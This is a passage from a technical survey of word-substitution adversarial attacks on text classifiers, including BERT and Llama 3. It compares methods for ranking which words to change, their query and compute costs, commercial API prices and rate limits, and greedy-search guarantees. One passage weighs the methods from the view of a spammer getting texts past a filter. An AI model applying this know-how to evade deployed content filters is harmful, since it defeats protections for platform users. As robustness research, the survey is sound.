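| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 69.34 | 99.51 | 30.17 |

The plain gradient was no better than chance. Gradient times input was barely better, even though it estimates the effect of setting a token's embedding to zero, which is the change this test makes. The estimate is therefore far from the real effect here, either because each zeroing is a large step or because the test zeroes many tokens together. Integrated gradients look better, but most of their lead over random comes from keeping the top tokens. In the first column, the only one that resembles an attack, their lead is about 3 points.

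Results varied widely by task. For questions about a passage, the difference was −3.27 for the gradient, 29.15 for gradient times input and 61.61 for integrated gradients, compared with 1.75 for random scores.

Jantsch and colleagues' own method, in the last row of the table, also takes one forward and one backward pass. Instead of using the exact derivative, it treats parts of the network as linear, with their current activations held fixed, and sends the direction that favours the correct answer back through them. The results suggest that one backward pass can give a much better ranking than the ordinary gradient. They did not test removal scoring, so it is unknown how close the method comes to it.

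*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that an earlier test can easily mislead because it keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, which favours methods that give high scores to everything. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while gradient-based scores kept 18 to 21. The random scores therefore did better on the test, with 0.132 against at most 0.089 for the gradient-based scores.

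Huang and Chan raise every score to a power chosen so that each method keeps the same expected number of words. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 keep 1.5 words on average. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which lowers the average to 1.07 words without changing the ranking.

With this correction, gradient-based scores beat random ones at finding words that were enough to preserve the output. Across five datasets, they averaged 0.50 to 0.51 on one model and 0.46 to 0.47 on the other, compared with 0.43 and 0.37 for random scores. Value Zeroing, which blanks out one token at a time as removal scoring does, did about as well as the gradients, and no method was consistently best.

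The reverse test, which removes high-scoring words, is more relevant to an attack, and its results are less encouraging. On film-review sentences, removing words by random scores changed the output of both Llama and Mistral more than using Value Zeroing or any of the four gradient-based baselines. When a method did beat random scores in this test, it generally had to remove about 60% of the words or more, far beyond what an attack may change.

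The rankings may still be useful for attacks. The test removes words at random in proportion to their scores, so the result depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order, and a high-scoring word may stay in by chance. The test also averages over every share from 5% to 95%. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the top words are in the wrong order or the model needs more context.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses a different standard: a simple model fitted to the effects of many partial deletions of one prompt. It treats this model as close to ideal and tries to predict it from attention weights. Learning how much weight to give each attention head takes about as much computation as 64,000 forward passes, but the learned weights can be reused on new prompts. Scores do well by this standard when they predict the effect of deleting several parts of the prompt together,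 so a score that perfectly matches the effects of single deletions could still fall short.

### Testing scores against replacements

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which compares scoring methods on six models, warns that the results of deletion tests depend on whether the tester masks tokens or replaces them. This is the main difficulty in applying such tests to word-substitution attacks, because the attacks replace words, while all the tests above delete, mask or zero them.

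A direct test would be to query the target model with every permitted replacement for every word, record the largest fall in confidence for each word, and correlate those falls with the scores. For a 20-word sentence with 50 candidates per word, that takes 1,000 queries. PWWS makes the same kind of queries for its ranking, and a researcher with a local copy of the model could easily run them.

*On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020) measures both word importance and the effect of substitutes on an example, but doesn't correlate them. It scores each original word by replacing it with an unknown-word token, and each substitute by putting it into the text. In a news item about HP servers, most models depended on "Storage", "servers" and "HP". Among the substitutes for "Storage", "depot" had the largest effect on most models. An attacker could use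 the unknown-token score to choose "Storage", but couldn't tell from it how heavily the outcome would depend on the choice of substitute.

Jin, Dong and Li's experiment in *RIFT* comes closer to a direct test. Gradient-times-input scores matched the measured effects of replacing words far less closely than the effects of two sets of replacements matched each other. The scores therefore missed much of what a single score per word could have captured. But the replacements were random tokens, so the result may not hold for an attack that uses near-synonyms.

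Some attacks account for the effect of replacements when ranking words. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) multiplies each word's attention score by a score derived from its synonyms. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) starts with TextFooler's removal ranking, then learns which words tend to appear in successful attacks by fitting a logistic regression to the replacements it has already tried. A word's coefficient measures its contribution to fooling the model, which can differ from its contribution to the original prediction.

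The choice of standard could also change whether gradients or removal scores appear more accurate. Unlike a removal score, HotFlip's estimate takes the new word into account, so it might predict the effect of replacements better even if it did worse on every masking test. Its gradient would still need to be accurate over a step as long as a word swap, and Jantsch and colleagues' results for zeroed embeddings give little reason to assume that it is.

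## How the cost of ranking grows with text length

An attacker tests candidate replacements in the same way whichever ranking comes first. The costs differ only in how the attacker produces the ranking and how many words the attack then has to try. Let W be the number of words in the text, T the number of candidate replacements tested for each word, and k the number of words the attack tries before it succeeds or gives up. The attack then takes

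- with removal scoring: 1 + W + kT queries
- with gradient scoring: one forward pass, one backward pass and kT queries

The extra query in the first line is for the unaltered text. Only the removal ranking needs more queries as the text gets longer.

### When removal scoring pays for itself

Removal scoring can still be cheaper overall if its order is better, because the attack then tries fewer words. Suppose the attack tries k_r words in the removal order and k_g in the gradient order. Ignoring the two or three passes that both methods need, removal scoring is cheaper when (k_g − k_r) × T > W, or

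k_g − k_r > W / T

For a 200-word text with 10 candidates per word, ranking words by removal reduces the total number of queries only if the resulting order avoids testing candidates for more than 20 words. The table gives this break-even number of words for texts of average length from the usual datasets.

| Dataset | Words | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 20 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
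| AG News | 43 | 8.6 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| Yelp | 157 | 31.4 | 15.7 | 3.1 |
| IMDB | 215 | 43 | 21.5 | 4.3 |

Removal scoring breaks even with a gradient order when it saves the attack from trying 1/T of the words in the text, whatever the text's length. With 10 candidates per word, that is a tenth of the words. A successful TextFooler attack on a full film review changes about 13 words. If an attack using removal scoring tried only those 13, one using a gradient order would have to try at least 35 before removal scoring used fewer queries.

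Whether ranking saves queries overall therefore depends as much on the rules for replacements as on text length. Loose rules allow many candidates per word, so each word tried in vain uses many queries, and a better order soon saves more queries than the ranking took. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025), which attacks language models by asking them how confident they are, allows 50 candidates per word and can first rank words by deletion. On an average news item, that ranking makes up for its own queries if it saves the attack from trying one unhelpful word, but it would have to save nine under strict rules that leave five candidates per word.

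TextFooler's rules are fairly loose. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* reports an average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review. Ranking accounts for about 215 of these, or 19%, compared with 18% on Yelp and 12% on AG News. The other 919 queries on an IMDB review would cover at least 18 words at 50 candidates each, so the program evidently tried more words than it changed.

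A black-box attacker can use the same break-even rule to decide whether to rank the words at all. A random order uses no queries. With a budget of 300 queries for a 200-word text and 10 candidates per word, the attacker can try 9 words after removal scoring, or 29 in a random order. Yoo and colleagues observed this effect. A random order succeeded more often than removal scoring at the smallest budgets, but less often at larger ones.

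### Queries, computation and waiting time

A forward pass takes more computation on a long text than on a short one, but each counts as one query. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimates about 2N arithmetic operations per token, where N is the number of parameters outside the embeddings, plus a term for attention that grows with the length of the text.

The attention term is small for most classifiers. According to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, attention takes more computation than the rest of a typical model only when the number of tokens is more than eight times the length of the model's internal vectors. For the standard small version of BERT, that threshold is about 6,100 tokens, but BERT reads at most 512. The computation for one pass is therefore roughly proportional to the length of the text.

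For a text of W words, removal scoring makes about W passes, each over about W words, so its computation grows with W². Doubling the length doubles the number of queries but quadruples the computation. Gradient scoring always makes one forward and one backward pass, so its computation only doubles.

A backward pass takes more computation than a forward pass. Most of a network's computation is multiplying each layer's inputs by its weights. In training, the backward pass computes derivatives with respect to both the inputs and the weights, and each takes about as much computation as the original multiplication. *CWM* (2025) and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) both use the resulting 2:1 ratio. Epoch AI's *backward forward FLOP ratio*, which also counts the weight updates made in training, gives a range from 1:1 to 3:1, with 2:1 as the usual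 value.

An attacker doesn't update the weights, so a gradient ranking needs only the derivatives with respect to the inputs. Without the weight derivatives, the backward pass can take little more computation than a forward pass. The ranking then takes slightly more computation than two forward passes, compared with three when all the derivatives are computed.

The table uses the higher figure. It assumes BERT's 85 million parameters outside the embeddings and one token per word, and it leaves out attention.

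| Words in the text | Removal ranking (billion operations) | Gradient ranking (billion operations) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 71 | 10 | 7 |
| 43 | 321 | 22 | 15 |
| 157 | 4,210 | 80 | 53 |
| 215 | 7,890 | 110 | 72 |

Waiting time follows a different pattern, because the attacker knows all the shortened texts in advance and can send them together. The attacker can also test all the candidates for one word together, but must finish that word before starting the next, since each trial starts from the text as changed so far. With enough hardware to run each batch at once, removal scoring takes about as long as one forward pass, which is less than a gradient ranking takes. The removal order would then make up for the time spent on scoring as soon as it spared the attacker from trying one word.

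Ranking a 215-word review requires processing 216 texts, which contain about 46,000 words in total. Once a processor is fully occupied, a larger batch takes proportionally longer, so waiting time again depends on the amount of computation.

### Why a gradient ranking made TextFooler only twice as fast

Yoo and Qi timed TextFooler on 1,000 IMDB reviews against a BERT classifier, first with its usual removal ranking and then with a gradient ranking. They also timed their own attack, A2T, which uses the gradient ranking and checks with a smaller model that the new text keeps the original meaning.

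| Attack | Running time (seconds) | Per review |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17,268 | 17.3 |
| TextFooler with gradient ranking | 8,760 | 8.8 |
| A2T | 5,988 | 6.0 |

A gradient ranking replaces more than 200 forward passes per review with one pass in each direction, yet the attack became only 1.97 times as fast. The reason is that ranking is only part of the attack. If it takes a share s of the running time and becomes r times as fast, the whole attack becomes

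1 / (1 − s + s/r)

times as fast. For an average review, r is about 72 by the count above. A speed-up of 1.97 then implies that s was about one half, assuming that the attack did the same amount of other work with both rankings. Even a ranking that took no time at all would have made TextFooler only twice as fast.

The other half of the time goes to finding candidates, checking them and querying the target model with those that pass. Running TextFooler's sentence-encoding model takes time even though it doesn't count as a query. A2T replaces that encoder, which saved another 2,772 seconds, almost a third of the remaining time. With a gradient ranking, one round of Yoo and Qi's adversarial training would take about 10 hours with TextFooler instead of 19, and less than 7 with A2T.

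Ranking takes only 19% of the 1,134 queries per IMDB review, which seems at odds with its taking half the time. If all queries took equally long and nothing else took any time, removing the ranking queries would make the attack only 1.23 times as fast. Yoo and Qi may have allowed fewer candidates per word, as they did in their robustness tests, which would leave fewer queries after the ranking. The twofold gain therefore applies to their settings and not to TextFooler in general.

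### What the queries cost on a commercial service

An attacker who queries someone else's model pays for each text. According to *Cloud Natural Language pricing*, Google Cloud charges for sentiment analysis in units of 1,000 characters, and a shorter text counts as a full unit. The first 5,000 units each month are free. An older price list from O'Reilly gives the price after that as $1 per 1,000 units, up to a million units. AWS's *Amazon Comprehend* page lists $0.0001 per 100 characters, with a minimum of 300 characters per request.

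At these prices, ranking the words of a 20-word sentence by removal costs about 2 cents at Google and 0.6 cents at Amazon. Ranking those of a 157-word review of about 850 characters costs about 16 cents at Google and 14 cents at Amazon. A longer text needs more queries at both services, but Amazon's bill grows faster because each query also costs more, while Google's price per query stays the same until the text exceeds 1,000 characters.

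A complete TextFooler attack on a Yelp review takes an average of 827 queries, which would cost about 83 cents at Google and 74 cents at Amazon. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* estimates that one successful attack costs $0.50 to $1 at Google's prices, assuming 1,000 queries of 500 characters each. It counts these queries as 500 units, but Google bills each request separately, so they would be 1,000 units and the correct figure is $1.

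Services also limit how fast an attacker can send queries. Google Cloud allows 600 requests a minute and 800,000 a day by default, although customers can ask for more. At 600 a minute, ranking the 157-word review takes at least 16 seconds and the full attack at least 83 seconds, even if the attacker sends the queries in parallel. The daily limit allows about 970 such attacks. Jigsaw will close its *Perspective API*, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, on December 31, 2026, and stopped considering requests for higher limits in February.

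### Ranking again after each change

All these costs assume that the attacker ranks the words once. Ranking again after every change can reveal words that only become important later, such as "wonderful" once the attacker has neutralised "brilliant". With removal scoring, the attacker has to score every word not yet changed, so an attack that changes k words spends

W + (W − 1) + … + (W − k + 1) = kW − k(k − 1)/2

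queries on ranking. Gradient scoring needs one forward and one backward pass each time. A full greedy search doesn't rank at all. At each step it tests every permitted swap at every position and keeps the best one, which takes up to W²T queries if it goes on to change most of the text.

The table compares these searches on a 200-word text with 10 candidates per word, assuming each search changes 13 words and wastes no trials. A forward and backward pass together count as three queries.

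| Search | Ranking | Testing replacements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ranking, once | 3 | 130 | 133 |
| Gradient ranking after each change | 39 | 130 | 169 |
| Removal ranking, once | 201 | 130 | 331 |
| Removal ranking after each change | 2,523 | 130 | 2,653 |
| Full greedy search | – | – | 25,221 |

For gradient scoring, the 12 extra rankings are equivalent to trying about four more words, so they may well save more than they use. For removal scoring, they take 2,322 queries, as many as trying 232 words. The text has only 200 words, so repeated removal ranking can't save queries at this length, however good the new order is. More generally, it can't save queries once the number of changes exceeds T. An attacker might still use it to change fewer words or to succeed on more texts.

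Yoo and colleagues confirmed these patterns on real classifiers, where the number of queries grew in proportion to text length for attacks that ranked the words once, and with the square of the length for greedy search and beam search. They recommend ranking for texts longer than a few sentences and beam search for shorter ones.

In each round of their attack, Lei and colleagues rank the words by gradient again and test combinations of replacements for the top five. They compared this attack with a greedy method that chooses one word at a time by querying the model, and with a method that also uses the gradient to choose the replacements. The target was a convolutional network, and each attack could change up to 20% of the words.

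| Attack | Success on fake-news articles | Relative time | Success on Yelp reviews | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, by querying the model | 28.4% | 1.00 | 45.0% | 1.00 |
| Repeated gradient ranking | 45.4% | 0.21 | 55.9% | 0.24 |
| Gradient also chooses replacements | 12.8% | 0.14 | 9.1% | 0.14 |

The gradient was therefore much more useful for choosing which words to change than for choosing their replacements. But the comparison favours Lei and colleagues' attack, because the target network switched off a random 5% of its units at every query, so the same text could get different outputs. This noise could hide the effect of a single swap more easily than the effect of five.

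Testing combinations of replacements can also take far more queries than ranking the words. Five words with 15 replacements each have 16^5 = 1,048,576 combinations, counting the option of leaving a word unchanged. The short running times suggest that the attack tested far fewer, presumably because the rules on meaning left few replacements for most words.

### When greedy search is close to the best possible

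Lei and colleagues looked for conditions under which greedy search can't miss the best combination of words by much. They define f(S) as the highest output for a chosen wrong class that the attacker can reach by changing only words in the set S. The function f is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns, if for every set X contained in a larger set Y, and every word i outside Y,

f(X + i) − f(X) ≥ f(Y + i) − f(Y)

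A word then helps the attacker most when it is the first to change, and never helps more because other words have changed already.

Diminishing returns lead to a guarantee in a few steps. Suppose the best set of m words would raise the output by G. At any point in the search, adding all m of those words would close whatever gap to G remains. Their separate gains must add up to at least that gap, so at least one of them closes 1/m of it. Greedy search picks the word with the largest gain, so it closes at least as much. After m picks, the remaining gap is at most

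(1 − 1/m)^m × G

which is always less than G/e, or about 0.37G. Greedy search therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible rise.

That may still not change the label. Suppose the best three swaps would raise the probability of a wrong class from 5% to 65%. With m = 3, the guarantee is 70% of that rise, which brings the probability to only 47%.

The guarantee also applies only to the full greedy search, which needs the most queries of the methods in the earlier table. An attack that ranks the words only once can do much worse, even if its importance scores are perfect. Suppose that changing any one of three words raises the classifier's output for the wrong class by 0.20, but changing all three also raises it by only 0.20 because they supply the same evidence. Three other words each add 0.19 independently. If the attack can change three words, a single ranking selects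 the first three and gains 0.20, while greedy search selects one of them and two of the others and gains 0.58.

Lei and colleagues prove diminishing returns for two kinds of simplified network. One is a convolutional network, which compares short windows of words with a set of patterns and keeps the strongest match for each. The proof requires that the windows don't overlap, that no pattern lowers the target class's score, and that no replacement weakens any match. The other is a recurrent network whose memory is a single number, with positive weights and an activation function that rises more and more slowly. The networks in their experiments were more complex, including a recurrent one with 512 memory units.

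The result for convolutional networks also requires each word to have only one replacement, a condition Lei and colleagues don't state. For example, a network might add up the strongest matches for three patterns, A, B and C. The first word has two possible replacements, one matching A and B and the other matching only C. The second word's only replacement matches A, and the third's matches B. Allowing only the first word to change gives an output of at most 2, and also allowing either the second or the third to change doesn't raise it. Allowing all three to change gives 3, because the first word can then use the replacement that matches C. When the first word can already change, the second therefore adds nothing without the third but adds 1 with it, which is the opposite of diminishing returns.

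Redundant words such as "brilliant" and "wonderful" cause the same problem in ordinary reviews, because changing the second word has more effect once the first has changed. The conditions for the convolutional network don't cover this case, because they apply to attacks that add evidence for the new class but not to attacks that remove evidence for the old one.

Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on models like BERT may have approximately diminishing returns. Consistent with this, greedy search came within 6.4 percentage points of the success rate of a beam search that kept eight partial solutions, across 15 combinations of model, dataset and replacement rules. But a particle swarm search, which evolves a population of altered texts, fooled BERT on 74.9% of Yelp reviews under one set of rules, against 63.2% for greedy search. The particle swarm search used about 20 times as many queries,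 so greedy search had missed combinations that took many more queries to find.

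## Black-box rankings that use fewer queries

An attacker who sees only confidence scores can avoid sending one query per word by removing a whole stretch of text in each query, or by taking word-importance scores from elsewhere, such as earlier attacks or another model. Both methods lose some information about the text being attacked, so the word ranking usually gets worse, and the attack may use some of the saved queries to test replacements for the wrong words.

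### Important sentences first

In a review, most sentences describe facts and only a few carry the opinion. Li and colleagues built the black-box version of TextBugger on this observation. The program

1. splits the text into sentences and sends each one to the target model by itself;
2. drops the sentences that the model puts in a different class from the full text;
3. sorts the rest by the model's confidence in the full text's class;
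4. scores the words of the top sentence by removal and modifies them in order;
5. goes on to the next sentence if the label has not changed.

For a 215-word review with ten sentences of about 21 words each, ranking the sentences takes ten queries, and ranking the words of the top sentence takes about 21 more. An attack that succeeds within that sentence therefore uses about 31 queries on ranking instead of 215. An attack that has to go through all ten sentences uses 225. The sentence queries also take little computation, because together they contain only the review's 215 words.

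The model scores each sentence without the rest of the review. For example, "The ending is another matter" conveys no opinion on its own, but it is a complaint when it follows three paragraphs of praise.

Li and colleagues timed TextBugger and DeepWordBug on ten sentiment classifiers, most of them commercial services, but did not count queries. On full film reviews, TextBugger was faster by a median factor of about 6.8. Against Google's service, it took an average of 33 seconds per text, compared with 267 for DeepWordBug. TextBugger was also faster on the single-sentence texts from Rotten Tomatoes, by a median factor of about 3.5, even though searching for the best sentence cannot help there. Much of the difference must therefore come from other parts of the attack. DeepWordBug chose its misspellings at random and changed 10% of the words, while TextBugger chose the most damaging change for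 each word and usually changed fewer words.

They also say the cost grows more slowly than the length of the text. In their tests on texts of up to 200 words, the time levelled off after about 60 words for IBM's service but kept rising for Google's and Microsoft's. The number of sentences still grows in proportion to length, at about one-twentieth the rate of the number of words.

### Searching by halves

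Ghosh and Rusert (2025), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, adapt binary search to finding important words. Their program queries the model with the first half of the text removed, then with the second half removed. It keeps the half whose removal lowered the model's confidence more, splits that half in two, and repeats the process until a single word is left. At every step it removes the segment from the full text, so the model still receives all the other words.

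Their example is the review "This movie is definitely the worst I have ever seen!", which the model classifies as negative with 90% confidence. The table shows how far that confidence falls at each split.

| Parts compared | Confidence without the first part | Confidence without the second part |
|---|---|---|
| First five words and last five words | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| "worst I" and "have ever seen" | 0.3 | 0.6 |
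| "worst" and "I" | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The search finds "worst" with six queries after the one for the full text, where removing every word would take ten. The saving is small here, but doubling the length of the text adds only one more split, which takes two queries. A text of n words needs about log2(n) splits, so finding the first word takes about

2 × log2(n)

queries, or 15.5 for a 215-word review. On 1,000 IMDB reviews and a classifier built on ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, the search took 17.2 queries on average, against 230.6 for full removal scoring. On AG News it took 12.5, against 39.5.

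The paper's prose is a better guide to reimplementing the method than the pseudocode in its appendix. The pseudocode sends the model each half by itself instead of removing it, then picks the half with the larger fall in confidence, which is the half with less evidence for the class.

An attack usually needs more than one word, so the program stores every score in a tree. To find the next word, it takes the unexplored segment whose removal lowered the confidence most. In the example, "I" already has its own score, so choosing it takes no more queries, while finding a word within "have ever seen" takes two or four. Finding ten words took 57.0 queries on IMDB and 35.9 on AG News, where this is hardly fewer than scoring every word.

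If the attack continues until every word has a score, the method uses about twice as many queries as removal scoring. A tree that ends in n single words has 2n − 2 segments below the full text, and each segment takes one query, so a 215-word review takes 428 queries.

### What a group score hides

A segment can contain evidence for both classes. Suppose that removing "superb" from the first half of a positive review would lower the confidence by 0.30, removing "dull" from the same half would raise it by 0.25, and removing "pleasant" from the second half would lower it by 0.10. If these effects are additive, removing the whole first half lowers the confidence by 0.05, while removing the whole second half lowers it by 0.10. The search therefore continues in the second half, where it finds "pleasant" and misses "superb".

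Group removal partly helps with redundant words. In the earlier review where "brilliant" and "wonderful" supply the same evidence, removing either word alone changes nothing, but removing a half that contains both lowers the confidence sharply. The search can follow this drop until a split separates the two words. If they are adjacent and only the last split separates them, the search finds one of them. Otherwise, it ends at a nearby word, chosen more or less by chance.

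Larger deletions also damage the text more. Pham and colleagues found that deleting about half the tokens lowers a classifier's accuracy far more than deleting one. This matters little when the program compares two halves of the same size, since deleting either does similar damage. But when it chooses where to look for the next word, it may compare a single word with a segment of 50, and the longer segment has an advantage unrelated to its meaning.

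Ghosh and Rusert checked how closely their ranking agrees with full removal scoring. The table compares each method's ten highest-ranked words, with ten random words as a baseline.

| Measure | AG News, BinarySelect | AG News, random | IMDB, BinarySelect | IMDB, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words shared with removal's top ten | 5.7 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Texts where removal's top word is missing | 25.5% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 92.1% |

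The agreement is well above chance but still weak. In more than half of the film reviews, the word that removal scoring ranks first is not among BinarySelect's ten. The random figures look too high. Two random sets of ten positions in a 230-word text should share about 0.4 positions on average, not 1.7. The comparison presumably matches words by spelling, so one "the" counts as a match for another, which would raise BinarySelect's figures too.

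### How BinarySelect fares in an attack

The overlap cannot show which ranking is more useful to an attacker, so Ghosh and Rusert ran the same attack with both. The attack replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. The table gives the results for BERT on IMDB reviews, with success rates calculated from the accuracies Ghosh and Rusert report.

| Words the attack may change | Success, full removal | Success, BinarySelect | Queries, full removal | Queries, BinarySelect |
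|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.9% | 10.8% | 265 | 82 |
| 15 | 44.4% | 28.5% | 317 | 173 |
| 30 | 60.7% | 45.1% | 373 | 268 |
| 50 | 74.6% | 61.5% | 425 | 361 |
| Any number | 96.1% | 95.1% | 578 | 746 |

When the attacker may change at most a fixed number of words, from 5 to 50, BinarySelect uses fewer queries than full removal but succeeds much less often. A fairer comparison is between BinarySelect with up to 30 changes and full removal with up to 15, which succeed about equally often. BinarySelect then uses 268 queries instead of 317. The attacker saves queries by changing more words, which is a poor choice if people will read the result. With no limit, BinarySelect needs more queries than full removal and still succeeds slightly less often.

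The loss was smaller on Yelp. With up to 15 changes allowed, BinarySelect had a success rate of 47.1% using 150 queries, compared with 52.6% using 222. On AG News it saved no queries, using 127 compared with 125.

BinarySelect is best for texts that need few changes, so Ghosh and Rusert tried combining it with full removal. On IMDB reviews and DistilBERT, with no limit on changes, full removal took 407 queries and BinarySelect took 526. Using BinarySelect only for texts that needed at most 30 changes, and full removal for the rest, would have taken 341, but a real attacker doesn't know in advance which texts those are. The classifier's confidence in the original text was a weak guide, and rules based on it took 419 to 422 queries, slightly more than full removal alone.

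### Stopping the split early

In a November 2025 follow-up, Belde and colleagues, including Rusert, try to keep the query savings when an attack has to change many words. They first generalise the split from two parts to N. Finding the first word in a text of n words then takes about N × log_N(n) queries. For 215 words, that is 15.5 queries with two parts, 14.7 with three and 18.0 with six. Three parts also did best in the attacks, where the differences were larger.

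The results for many parts are harder to explain. Splitting a text into 24 parts took 732 queries on IMDB, while removal scoring, which is the same as splitting it into as many parts as there are words, took only 425. One possible cause is that the program divides even a short segment into 24 parts and queries the model for the empty ones.

Hybrid Select stops splitting once a segment contains 10% of the text or less, and then removes that segment's words one by one. This avoids the lowest levels of the tree, which contain most of its segments. BinarySelect needs 398 queries to score every word of a 200-word text. With two parts per split, Hybrid Select needs 230, of which 30 are for the segments and 200 for the words.

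A sentence-level version begins by removing each sentence in turn and sending the model the rest of the text. This measures each sentence's importance in context, unlike TextBugger, which sends the model each sentence alone. Another variant, Dynamic Select, chooses N based on the text's length. The attacker must first find the best N for each range of lengths by attacking a separate set of texts.

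The table gives results on IMDB when the attack may change any number of words. The query counts cover successful attacks only, and both hybrids in the table split into three parts.

| Ranking | DistilBERT: success | Queries | Words changed | Llama 3: success | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full removal | 99% | 425 | 7% | 98% | 430 | 7% |
| BinarySelect | 98% | 484 | 9% | 98% | 547 | 10% |
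| Hybrid Select | 98% | 392 | 8% | 100% | 427 | 10% |
| Sentence-level Hybrid Select | 98% | 362 | 9% | 97% | 454 | 10% |
| Dynamic and Hybrid Select combined | 99% | 395 | 8% | 98% | 415 | 9% |

Belde and colleagues report a saving in queries of up to 25.82% and give a fall from 484 to 362 as their example. That fall is measured against BinarySelect, which used more queries than the usual method, full removal. Compared with full removal, the saving is 15%. On Llama 3, the best combination saved only 3.5%, and the sentence-level version took more queries than full removal (436 to 459, depending on the number of parts).

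On DistilBERT, full removal uses about 216 of its 425 queries for the ranking and the other 209 to test replacements. It changes about 15 words, so it uses about 14 replacement queries per changed word. BinarySelect changes about 19 words, which would take about 270 queries at the same rate. That leaves about 214 for the ranking, about as many as full removal uses. The sentence-level version also changes about 19 words but uses only about 90 queries for the ranking. This calculation is rough because the published percentages are rounded and the attack also tests words that it ends up not changing.

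The methods also keep old scores while the text changes. Belde and colleagues' pseudocode scores each new segment on the text as altered so far but leaves earlier scores in the tree, then goes to the segment with the lowest confidence. Replacements have usually lowered the confidence by then, so a segment scored late looks more important than it would have at the start.

Some of the largest relative savings from group removal are on short texts, although long texts should gain most. In attacks on DistilBERT using Rotten Tomatoes sentences, Hybrid Select took 38 queries and full removal took 50, with success rates of 77% and 78%. On Yelp reviews, which are longer, the best methods took 319 queries against 329.

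The success rates are also close only when the attack can change any number of words. When the attack on DistilBERT could change at most 15 words of an IMDB review, full removal succeeded on 56% of texts with 279 queries on average, including failed attacks. Sentence-level Hybrid Select succeeded on 41% with 128 queries. An attacker with one text to get past a filter would prefer full removal, but a spammer with thousands of texts, who needs only some of them to get through, would need about 310 queries per success with the hybrid and about 500 with full removal.

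### One score for each vocabulary word

Removal scoring queries the model again for a word each time it appears in a new text. *CRank* (Chen and Liu, 2021) instead scores each word once and saves the result. To score "dumb", it sends the model the word with three mask tokens on each side and records the confidence. The model returns a probability for every class, so the same query can be used for texts from any class.

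The number of queries CRank saves depends on how many texts the attacker has. For 1,000 film reviews of 266 words each, removal scoring takes 266,000 queries. If the reviews contain 20,000 different words in total, CRank takes 20,000 queries, or 20 per review. For a single review, CRank saves only the repeat queries for words that appear more than once.

The score ignores the rest of the sentence, so "favorite" counts as praise even in "This is not my favorite restaurant". But redundant words don't lower each other's scores, as they do in removal scoring. In the review with two equally strong signals, removal scoring gives both "brilliant" and "wonderful" a score of 0. The model would be 95% confident given either word alone, so CRank would rank both near the top.

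Chen and Liu tested the method on a convolutional and a recurrent network. The table gives the averages over both.

| Texts (average length in words) | Success, removal | Success, CRank | Queries, removal | Queries, CRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review phrases (17) | 75.9% | 75.6% | 23 | 12 |
| AG News (38) | 51.5% | 59.4% | 50 | 21 |
| IMDB (266) | 73.2% | 62.8% | 233 | 43 |

Chen and Liu emphasise that, averaged over the three datasets, CRank used 25 queries instead of 102, with a success rate one percentage point lower. The success rate was 8 points higher on AG News but 10 points lower on long reviews, where CRank saves the most queries. They link the gain to the number of classes, though AG News was their only dataset with more than two.

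Removing the masks around the word lowered the average success rate from 65.9% to 62.9%. Raising a word's stored score after a successful attack and lowering it after a failure made almost no difference.

Two features of the test favour CRank. The attack altered characters in words, which put them outside the model's vocabulary, so success did not depend on finding a good synonym. Neither network was a transformer, and a score computed without context may be a worse guide for a model like BERT, whose representation of a word depends heavily on the words around it.

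### Attention from another dataset

*A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) combines word scores from an attention network, which the attacker trains on other data, with a way of testing synonyms that needs fewer queries. The attack on a target trained on IMDB film reviews uses a network trained on Yelp business reviews, and vice versa. The network weights all the words of a text in one pass, without querying the target.

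The other part estimates how much the best replacement for a word would lower the target's confidence. PWWS measures this by querying the target with every synonym. The 2021 method puts each synonym into the text, turns the altered texts into vectors with a sentence encoder, and groups similar vectors by hashing. It then queries the target with only one text from each group.

The hash uses five random vectors. Each contributes one bit, which is 1 if its dot product with the text's vector is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. Two texts whose vectors are at an angle θ get the same bit with probability 1 − θ/π, with θ in radians, so they land in the same group with probability

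(1 − θ/π)^5

This is 0.87 for an angle of 5 degrees. The program tries 15 sets of random vectors and keeps the set that produces the fewest groups. The word's final score is its attention weight times the largest drop in confidence among the texts the program queried.

Grouping assumes that texts with similar meanings affect the target in similar ways, but adversarial attacks work because this is sometimes false. "Perfect performance by the actor" and "Spotless performance by the actor" mean nearly the same, yet the classifier in the earlier example gave them opposite labels with near certainty. If the hash groups "spotless" with harmless synonyms, the program may query one of them instead of "spotless".

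The method also needs at least one query for every word that has a permitted replacement. It therefore uses far fewer queries than PWWS, but the reduction is smaller compared with TextFooler. Against BERT on IMDB, it took 563 queries to PWWS's 1,584, with a success rate of 96.4% compared with 97.5%. Under TextFooler's rules, it took 750 queries to TextFooler's 1,130, with a success rate of 98.4% compared with 98.8%. The paper's headline reduction of 75% is an average that includes comparisons with two much slower searches, which evolve populations of texts.

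The next table shows what each part contributes on IMDB, under the rules of PWWS.

| Ranking | Success | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 90.5% | 13.3% | 508 |
| Attention only | 94.0% | 9.3% | 851 |
| Hashing only | 95.3% | 8.0% | 695 |
| Attention and hashing | 96.4% | 7.5% | 563 |

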